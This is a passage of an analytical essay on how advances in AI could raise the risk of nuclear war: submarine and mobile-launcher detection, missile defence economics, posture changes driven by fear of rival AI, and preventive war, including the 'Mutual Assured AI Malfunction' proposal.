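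*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed the technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and better acoustic equipment. Only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and Sanchez expects it to be gradual, partly because software that responds to fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. Stefanick argues that no algorithm can fully eliminate that trade-off in a noisy ocean.

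Pimpale considers satellites more promising. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might detect a stationary one. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, says lidar can currently reach a depth of about 200 metres at most, and Pimpale acknowledges that it needs clear weather. According to the abstract of a talk Sanchez gave at MIT, satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, is less sceptical, and expects networks of intelligent sensors to make even the quietest submarine harder to hide.

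A satellite that spotted a submarine would soon lose it, so Pimpale's attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each boat. Bruce Jones, co-author of Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), told *Newsweek* that physics limits such drones' range, speed and communication. The largest American model, the Orca, is about five years late, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could easily end up ahead in fielding new undersea technology over the next 10 to 15 years. The effect would be greatest in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, according to the testimony, but American missile submarines do not need to go there.

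Countries can also use the new technology to protect their own submarines. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast than across an ocean, so Stefanick expects Russia and China to use them to defend their bastions before anyone can use them to find distant submarines. A navy can also jam an enemy's sensors or play recordings of a submarine from a decoy. James Fearon, a political scientist, relays a suggestion that missile submarines could, as a last resort, move to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

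### Finding all of them at once

An attacker that finds most of a rival's submarines has achieved very little, because each of the others can destroy dozens of cities. The United States plans to build 12 submarines of its new Columbia class. Suppose that all 12 are at sea, and that an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one. (That is roughly what Chinese engineers claimed for an AI-driven hunting system which, the South China Morning Post reported, would leave a submarine a 5% chance of escape. Their study came from a helicopter institute, so it presumably concerns a search of a limited area.) If the 12 searches are independent, the chance that they all succeed is:

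**0.95^12 ≈ 0.54**

The attacker would therefore have a 46% chance of missing at least one boat. To be 95% sure of finding all 12, it would need a 99.6% chance of finding each.

But the searches would not be independent if they all relied on the same discovery. For example, a new sensor might have a 90% chance of working against the whole class of submarines. If it works, it finds each submarine 99.9% of the time, and if it doesn't, the attacker uses older methods that find each one half the time. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 95%, but the chance of finding all 12 rises to 89%.

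| Situation | Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 at sea, independent searches | 95% | 54% |
| 12 at sea, one shared breakthrough | 95% | 89% |
| Four at sea, independent searches | 95% | 81% |
| One at sea | 95% | 95% |

A single breakthrough therefore removes much of the safety that comes from having many submarines. But an attacker that relies on the shared sensor and fails will usually miss about six boats, rather than the one it would usually miss with independent searches, because the most likely reason for failure is that the sensor didn't work at all. One good decoy could have the same effect.

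The United Kingdom (last row of the table) normally has one missile submarine on patrol. Its other boats are in port, where satellites can see them, so the simultaneity problem does not protect it.

Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), objects that nobody could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and no attacker can rehearse it. This is persuasive about the strike as a whole but less so about tracking submarines. A navy that believed it was following a submarine could predict when the boat would return to port, then check by satellite. After a few years of correct predictions, the navy's leaders might reasonably trust the method, although the other side might be saving its best decoys for a war.

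### Mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. In Pimpale's scenario, the satellites that look for submarine wakes would also look for launchers. Radar works at night and through cloud, when crews have traditionally moved their launchers.

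Finding a launcher is only useful if it is still there when the weapon arrives. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to spot it in an image, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to reach it. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI spots it immediately, the radius halves and the area falls to about 1,260 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. The remaining delay is flight time, which better image analysis can't shorten. To do better, the attacker would have to fire from much closer or redirect its missiles in flight.

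The same geometry favours cheap countermeasures, because a launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in a circle with four times the area. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention nets over roads and dummy launchers, neither of which requires advanced AI. In a war, the defender could shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

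Having many launchers also makes it harder for an attacker to destroy the whole force. Russia has 324 intercontinental launchers on land. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, independently, it would have only a 72% chance of destroying them all.

Pimpale's strongest reply is that the attacker could strike before the launchers are on the move. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons during peacetime and have only a few submarines at sea. A surprise attack would then require finding those submarines and hitting everything else before the victim could launch.

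This makes the strike easier to carry out, but leaders have the least reason to attempt it in peacetime. They would be most tempted during a severe crisis, when they feared the other side was about to fire. By then, its launchers would have left their garrisons and more of its submarines would be at sea.

### Command networks and missile defence

Disabling a rival's command network would probably only delay retaliation. A cyberattack might give the attacker time to hunt for submarines, but Fearon expects its effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" that may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead.

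Missile defence would then have to stop the surviving missiles. According to Pimpale's longer study, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of stopping an intercontinental missile. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, and the shots were independent, it would have a 96% chance of stopping a given warhead. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, while an average American missile submarine carries at least seven times that many. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63%.

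AI could help predict where a missile is going and tell real warheads from decoys. But the software would need data on enemy decoys to learn the difference, and rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify that data. Winter-Levy adds that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and that a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

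Another approach is to put interceptors in orbit and destroy missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys. This takes many interceptors, because satellites keep moving and most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If the essay's figure is right, these could stop at most about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. That would be useless against Russia's full force, but it might be enough against the missiles that survived an attack, which are all that Pimpale's attacker needs to stop.

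Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance, the way people smuggle drugs.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it:

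**cost-exchange ratio = cost of neutralising one more weapon / cost of that weapon**

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can bankrupt the side building defences. But if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the cost advantage.

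Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs this much because most aerospace work is done at desks. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. Even the components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

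These figures support large savings, but smaller ones than the example assumes. The remaining 31–51% of spending goes on building and launching the rockets, so if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts for the mid-2030s would also require production costs to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. The example's hundredfold cut would require them to fall by at least 97%. That seems very unlikely without much better robots, and Pimpale says the forecast does not depend on them.

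The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. The table shows how the ratio changes without that assumption. In the last row, each missile releases five objects that might be warheads, and the defence fires four interceptors at each object.

| Interceptor price | Interceptors per missile | Cost-exchange ratio against a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 10 |
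| $1 million (tenfold cut) | 1 | 1 |
| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | 1 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | 20 | 2 |

Even a ratio well above 1 might not stop the United States, which is so much richer than Russia that it could afford the expense if it were determined enough. Pimpale may also have been too cautious about software progress. The longer study forecast that AI would finish multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, a level the strongest models were already approaching in late 2026.

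The ratio matters less if both sides have advanced AI, because the defender's missiles and decoys would get cheaper too. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years. China could copy much of what the United States was doing in that time. Russia has no comparable AI industry and is more exposed, although it starts with a far larger arsenal. The forum essay ranks the countries similarly, with the smaller nuclear powers the most vulnerable.

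### If military science speeds up

Stefanick's and Sanchez's forecasts both span decades, but they could fail much sooner if AI made science faster. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. The next ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress. By 2040, before the last of the 12 Columbia submarines had made its first patrol, the science of finding it would already be 50 years beyond what the submarine's designers expected it to face at the end of its service.

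Submarine builders can't keep up with that pace. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine runs from 2020 to 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If progress were ten times faster than normal, Stefanick's 20 years of safety would shrink to two.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and say there is no sound way to project how much AI will speed up science. A tenfold increase throughout the field seems unlikely to last. AI can generate ideas for sensors quickly, but someone must still build the sensors, test them at sea and install them by the thousand. Pimpale agrees that human-run experiments would eventually limit the speed of progress. Progress could also stop at a physical limit, since a century of research won't recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. AI might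 bring sudden advances in some areas, such as materials. Superconductors make very sensitive magnetic detectors but need extreme cooling. AI might discover one that works at higher temperatures, though none had been confirmed when Pruet and colleagues wrote.

The danger arises when one state turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rival can adapt. Winter-Levy calls these periods windows of vulnerability. Rivals would see a new fleet of satellites or underwater drones and have years to respond, but they might not notice better software running on data that the United States already collects. This makes Sanchez's finding somewhat less reassuring, since the one technology that Sanchez thinks will help, AI for passive sonar, is largely software.

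### Losing deterrence without a war

A state that loses its ability to retaliate may never be attacked, because its rival could demonstrate that it can disarm that state and then make demands. Pimpale's longer study compares a secret strike with an open build-up and finds that the open build-up might kill no one, because the weaker state could give in without a fight. Giving in would be a disaster for that state, and perhaps for everyone else if the winner governed badly, but it would not be a nuclear catastrophe.

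The stronger state might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm or conquer the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite its overwhelming technical superiority. They also doubt that a U.S. president would risk losing several cities by relying on an AI system to find every Chinese nuclear weapon.

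A strike's death toll would depend on how well it worked. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would fall below the threshold of 10 million deaths for a nuclear catastrophe, but a strike that missed one or two submarines could easily exceed it. Leaders might also be more willing to strike if they expected few casualties, which could raise the risk of catastrophe.

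How much retaliation leaders would accept is a political question. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is nearly worthless, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. Another view, which has long influenced American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. If the second view prevails, AI could increase the risk of war without making a perfect strike possible.

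Fearon thinks a planned strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first. Such a crisis seems the most likely way for AI-enabled counterforce to cause a nuclear catastrophe, and it requires only a partial loss of second-strike capability.

### An estimate for disarming strikes

The added risk comes from wars that begin because further AI progress makes one state able, or nearly able, to disarm another. This includes crises in which either side fires first for that reason. It does not include the risk from frightened states changing their nuclear postures in advance, which needs a separate estimate.

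| Case | Chance that AI has made a nuclear state's retaliation seriously vulnerable | Increase in nuclear risk if it has | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Central | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| High | 40% | 75% | 30% |

Both inputs are illustrative assumptions. The first is the chance that such a vulnerability exists in a typical year when this channel applies. For American submarines alone, Sanchez's and Stefanick's arguments would justify a figure well below 20%. The central case is higher because it covers all nine nuclear states, including some with few places to hide their weapons, and because AI may speed up military research. It excludes any vulnerability that ordinary improvements in sensors would have caused anyway.

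The second input starts from the 2024 survey, in which the median expert answered 10% for more detectable submarines. That answer was for a fairly mild loss of confidence, so a serious loss should have a larger effect. But a disarmed state might give in instead of fighting. An increase of 25% is a compromise between these considerations.

The high case requires AI to make military research several times faster while at least one major nuclear power adapts slowly. It is much higher than the high cases for warning errors and conventional escalation, because a breakthrough in detection could threaten most of a country's deterrent at once.

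Almost none of this risk exists yet, because most of the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would need have not been built. Even on Pimpale's timetable, they would not be ready before the mid-2030s. The central figure best applies from about 2040 to 2100, and the high one from about 2035. The danger would probably rise whenever one side gained an advantage and fall again once the other countered it.

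## Nuclear posture changes driven by fear of an adversary's AI

A rival's AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it never works, because a state that fears losing its deterrent may change how it deploys and controls its own weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew this conclusion from three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. It argued that a system for tracking nuclear launchers is destabilising if the other side thinks it might work. A system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that already does, perhaps because a state that expects to be disarmed next year can still fire its weapons now.

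Governments also have to act on guesses about a rival's AI capabilities, because silos and submarines take years to build and a state that waited for proof might respond too late. Proof would also be hard to get. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

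Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small chance of war could grow because each side fears the other's fear. A simple game shows how this could happen.

Suppose countries A and B are in a severe crisis, and each must decide whether to wait or strike. The table shows A's losses. A loses nothing if there is peace and 100 if B strikes first. If A strikes first, it loses 50, because it destroys some of the weapons that would have hit it. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so A's expected loss is 75. B's losses follow the same pattern, and all the numbers are invented.

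| A's choice | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Strike | 50 | 75 |

Both countries prefer peace, and A will wait if it is confident that B will. But if A thinks there is a probability p that B will strike, waiting has an expected cost of 100p, and striking costs 50(1 − p) + 75p. Striking is the better choice when:

**100p > 50 + 25p, or p > 2/3**

At first, countries A and B each see a 40% chance that the other will strike, so both wait. Then B hears that A has AI software that can find B's mobile launchers. B doesn't know that the software doesn't work, so it raises its estimate to 60%, which is still too low to justify striking. A notices B's alarm, cannot tell that B has decided to wait, and raises its own estimate to 70%. A now strikes, even though B was not going to attack and A knows its own software is useless.

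If both countries had secure retaliatory forces, A might lose 90 instead of 50 by striking first. A would then strike only if it was about 95% sure that B was going to attack, so the same rumour would not start a war.

Real leaders have more options than the game allows, such as phoning the adversary, and every nuclear crisis so far has ended without a nuclear strike. Uncertainty can also discourage an attack, according to the Modern War Institute's analysis. If AI improves decoys as well as sensors, neither side can be confident that striking first would reduce its losses.

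### How a frightened state might respond

The simplest response is to build more weapons. If an attack would destroy 95% of a state's missiles, and the state needs ten surviving missiles to deter the attack, then it needs 200. A treaty that capped both sides at 100 would leave it only five. Schelling noted in *The strategy of conflict* that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual answer about whether to limit missiles. A larger arsenal makes a first strike less attractive and does not by itself make a mistaken launch more likely, but any war that did happen would probably kill more people. Building more weapons may also be only a temporary solution. Pimpale warns that a rival with much better AI might be able to neutralise each new silo for less than it cost to build.

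Launch on warning makes a first strike less attractive, because the attacker's warheads might land on empty silos, but it also makes inadvertent war more likely. Russia may already have moved in this direction out of fear for its mobile missiles. Around 2000 it planned to rely on them and scrap the large silo-based missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later developed a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, whose silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without a separate defence system. Geist and Lohn think that worries about American threats to the mobile missiles changed Russia's plans, and that the new approach amounts to launching during an attack instead of waiting it out.

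A state could instead disperse its forces by sending more submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their garrisons. This makes a first strike less attractive, and it reduces the risk of inadvertent war if leaders become confident enough to wait out an alarm. But a sudden dispersal during a crisis looks like preparation for an attack, even to a rival that sees routine patrols as normal. For states that store warheads separately from their delivery systems, such as Pakistan, dispersal could also put live weapons in the hands of many more people.

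States may delegate or automate retaliation because they fear that an attack will kill their leaders before they can give an order. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the leadership. They seem to have rejected it in favour of Perimeter, which kept a human in the loop. In most accounts (summarised in Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026), Perimeter would first look for evidence of a nuclear attack and then try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, though Russian media report that it still exists and uses some form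 of AI.

Such a system makes an attack on a country's leaders less attractive, provided the attacker knows about it. It also makes inadvertent war more likely, because a sensor error and a communications failure could together leave the launch decision to a junior officer or a machine. It partly offsets this risk, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

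Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, although this might mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine. Modern War Institute analysts note that some American specialists want a "dead hand" for the United States. Horowitz is more sceptical that states will automate launch decisions, because leaders want to control escalation and militaries want reliable weapons. The Soviet decision to keep a human involved supports his view.

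States can also build delivery systems that evade defences, and the effects of these systems depend largely on their speed. Russia's Poseidon drone might travel at about 100 kilometres an hour, taking around four days to cover 10,000 kilometres. It would therefore be nearly useless for a surprise attack but a reasonable way to guarantee retaliation. Its main danger is an accident, since it would have to operate with little or no communication. Faster weapons that approach from unexpected directions also make a first strike against their owner less attractive, but they leave the other side less time to check a warning. Anti-satellite weapons are worse in this respect, because they could destroy the satellites that provide the warning.

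### What governments say about AI

China, Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan have all discussed AI and nuclear weapons, but none appears to have publicly cited a rival's AI as the reason for changing its own nuclear posture.

China and Russia described their fears at length in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They accused unnamed nuclear states of preparing to strike first with precise conventional or nuclear weapons, then use missile defences to stop a "radically weakened" retaliation. They also objected to missiles based close to their borders and weapons in space. They mentioned military AI once, as a subject on which countries should cooperate more. After a summit in May 2026, the two governments again pledged to cooperate on AI, including its military uses, according to the Asia Society.

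In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China blamed American missile defence and "war-fighting capabilities" for threatening strategic stability. Arms Control Today reports that China said it was improving its early warning, command systems and ability to penetrate missile defences, but did not explicitly explain its nuclear build-up. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) traces part of China's concern to American debates about "nuclear primacy" (the ability to disarm a rival) and to the official US aim of limiting the damage from retaliation. Neither nuclear primacy nor damage limitation depends on AI.

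The best evidence that AI worries these governments comes from outside analysts. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI against their retaliatory forces. The United States had tried something similar in the late 1980s with the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project that aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers.

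American officials have mostly discussed AI as something they want to use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help with "situational awareness and timely response". Pakistan has warned the UN that AI in nuclear weapon systems could cause miscalculation. Nazir and Imtiaz quote a Pakistani official, Zamir Akram, who said new technologies have entangled conventional and strategic weapons in ways that make escalation quicker. Akram was worried about crises and did not present this as a reason for a new posture. The public evidence on India is about its own adoption of AI, including on nuclear-capable warships.

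Official silence about AI is weak evidence that fear of it has no effect, since a government that doubted its deterrent would have good reason to keep quiet. Many of the complaints are also about things that AI would make easier, such as destroying missiles before launch. But the complaints aren't reliable evidence of motives either, because China and Russia would like to discourage American weapons programmes whether or not they feel threatened. The timing of states' actions is more informative.

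### Golden Dome as a test case

Golden Dome is an American plan to use weapons on the ground, at sea and in space to stop missiles of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and later set the end of 2029 as the target for completion, at an estimated cost of $175 billion. The order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before they are launched. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, expect no effective defence against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future. They still expect the plan to increase the risk of nuclear war, because rivals will prepare for what the system might one day be able to do. The plan is therefore a good test of whether states respond to a system that may never work, and whether AI is part of what they fear.

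Their history with missile defence suggests they do respond early. After the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences, it built far too few interceptors to stop a Russian attack. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin nevertheless presented new Russian delivery systems as a direct response to the withdrawal. Putin had an interest in blaming the United States, so the treaty's end may explain only some of these weapons.

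Chinese officials have reacted in similar terms to Golden Dome. They are particularly concerned about "active launch suppression", meaning pre-emptive strikes on China's missiles, according to an analysis from the US Air Force's Air University (2025). But Golden Dome cannot have started China's build-up, because outside analysts identified a large expansion in 2021, four years before Trump's order and a year before the release of ChatGPT. China's arsenal has nearly tripled since the start of the decade, according to *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026).

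Golden Dome could still prolong China's build-up. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that the shield could push China beyond its current plans just by looking capable of stopping a significant number of missiles. The Pentagon already expects China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, so a total well above that would be some evidence for the argument. Conversely, the Washington Times (2025) reports that US military intelligence gave China's missiles, including a projected increase from 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by 2035, as a key reason for building the shield.

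So far, the reaction has been more mixed than a simple arms race. In May 2026, China and Russia called Golden Dome a threat to stability but also endorsed keeping the warhead limits of the expired New START treaty, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2026). China gives up little by endorsing those limits, since its arsenal is well below them and it has repeatedly refused to negotiate over the arsenal's size.

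The case supports the idea that states prepare against weapons that do not yet work, but it is weak evidence that they fear AI in particular. The United States would probably pursue Golden Dome even if AI stopped improving, so most of the reaction to it belongs in the baseline. AI would add to that reaction by making interceptors much cheaper or by making a strike backed by missile defense look workable.

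### The added risk from posture changes

The added risk is the chance that fear of a rival's AI leads a major nuclear state to adopt a riskier posture than it otherwise would have, multiplied by the resulting increase in the risk of nuclear war.

| Case | Chance that fear of AI leads to a riskier posture | Increase in nuclear risk if it does | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
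| Central | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| High | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The chances are illustrative assumptions. The history of missile defence would justify a high figure for states reacting to unproven technology in general, but the central figure is only 30% because older fears would cause many of the same changes. For example, China already appears to be moving towards launch on warning, so that change would count only if AI made China go further or move sooner. Horowitz argues that states take fewer risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability, which suggests the danger is lowest for countries with secure submarines.

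Inadvertent war accounts for 8%, 20% and 50% of nuclear risk in the three cases, the same shares used in the estimate for warning errors. Russia and the United States are the two states best prepared to launch on warning. If a third state joined them and was about as prone to error, the risk of inadvertent war would rise by about half, which would raise total nuclear risk by 4%, 10% and 25%. Pre-emptive strikes based on a false fear of AI would add to these figures, while larger and better-hidden arsenals would reduce them. The estimate treats these two effects as cancelling out. If frightened states responded mostly by dispersing their weapons and putting them on submarines, nuclear risk could fall overall.

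These figures exclude crises in which AI really has made a state's retaliatory forces vulnerable, because the estimate for disarming strikes already covers them. They also exclude attacks on a rival's data centres.

The added risk is probably close to zero today, but it could reach the levels in the table by the early 2030s, well before anyone could build the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. It might also outlast the fear that caused it, because silos and warning systems stay in service for decades.

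## Power shifts, great-power war and preventive attacks on AI projects

AI could also give nuclear-armed states a new reason to go to war. A government that expects AI to make its rival much stronger may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. It might fight over an existing dispute, such as Taiwan, or carry out a preventive attack on the rival's AI project.

### The commitment problem

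War destroys things both sides value, so two governments that agreed on its likely outcome could both gain by dividing the disputed territory or influence without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fight when one is getting stronger. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot prove that it will honour them once it can demand more. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that several other explanations of war depend on the same commitment problem.

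Let the stake be worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but after the shift in power it would win with a lower probability, q. War costs the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R, both measured as fractions of the stake. Fighting now is therefore worth p − c_D to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state could later fight and expect (1 − q) − c_R, so the rising state will never settle for less than that. At most q + c_R is left for the declining state, which does better by attacking now if:

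**p − q > c_D + c_R**

In other words, the loss of military power has to be larger than the combined cost of the war. (This ignores anything the rising state could hand over before the shift, which is small if the shift is quick.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% to 30%, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. Attacking now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and would accept no less in a deal, which leaves the declining state at most 0.4. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining state 0.55 and the rising state 0.45, because a war today is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rising state. The declining state attacks anyway because the rising state would break the deal once it was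 stronger.

The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If the same 30-point fall took ten years, the rising state could make a small concession each year, and no single year's decline would be worth fighting a war to prevent.

Nuclear weapons raise an attacker's expected losses. If the probability of nuclear retaliation is r, and retaliation would do the attacker damage worth N times the stake, the right-hand side of the condition gains the term rN. The table keeps each side's ordinary losses from war at a tenth of the stake.

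| Fall in the chance of winning | Cost of nuclear retaliation | The declining state attacks if the chance of retaliation is |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | Any | It never attacks |
| 60% to 30% | 10 times the stake | Below 1% |
| 60% to 30% | Equal to the stake | Below 10% |
| 60% to zero | Equal to the stake | Below 40% |

In most disputes, losing several cities would be far worse than conceding, so even a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Leaders will accept much higher risks if they believe falling behind would destroy their country, since retaliation could then be little worse than waiting.

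A secure nuclear arsenal also weakens the motive for attacking, because it limits what a stronger rival can demand after power shifts. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous if AI threatens the weaker state's second-strike capability.

War can also start because the two sides disagree about who is stronger. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, their estimates add to 130%. The extra 30 points are more than the 20 points the two sides would lose by fighting, so no division of the stake satisfies both. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make such disagreements more common, because governments would judge its military value differently. After a secret cyberattack, one side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised.

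### Uneven growth and Taiwan

Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on one state outgrowing another. AI might shorten that process to a few years. If two economies started out equal and AI raised one's growth to 30% a year while the other's stayed at 3%, the first would be 3.2 times the size of the second after five years. At growth rates of 5% and 3%, the same gap would take about 60 years to open.

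Many AI researchers consider changes on this scale possible. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

But faster growth does not turn directly into military power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, and might not always succeed. States have also lived through large shifts in power without fighting. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, and the Soviet Union's power collapsed in the late 1980s. Soviet leaders did not start a war to stop that decline, perhaps partly because their nuclear arsenal protected them from the worst consequences.

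A shift in power seems most likely to lead to war over Taiwan, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. To the extent that American export controls keep the best chips out of China, losing those factories would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that feared falling behind might see an invasion or blockade as a way to slow the United States without striking American soil. The United States would also have more reason to defend the island.

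Both effects could be weak. China would lose chips and trade too, and new factories elsewhere will gradually make Taiwan less important. A Chinese government might also invade for reasons unrelated to AI, and that war would count toward the baseline risk.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI, players run governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed AI in the game but did not stop it, and made relations less stable. Because the players did not have to live with the results of a war, the game is better evidence that people think of such attacks than that real leaders would carry them out.

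### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) argued that states would not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. Each state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

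The proposal includes increasingly serious actions. A state might start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers, power supply or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres.

The argument rests on the commitment problem. An article in AI Frontiers points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise consider preventive war especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

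If MAIM works as intended, the leading state backs down and nobody attacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates three claims this requires: China must fear that American superintelligence would leave it powerless, China must be willing to act, and the United States must give way. The danger of war is greatest when China is frightened and willing to act but the United States does not give way.

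MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in ways that make this kind of failure more likely. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, lists the main objections to the proposal. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

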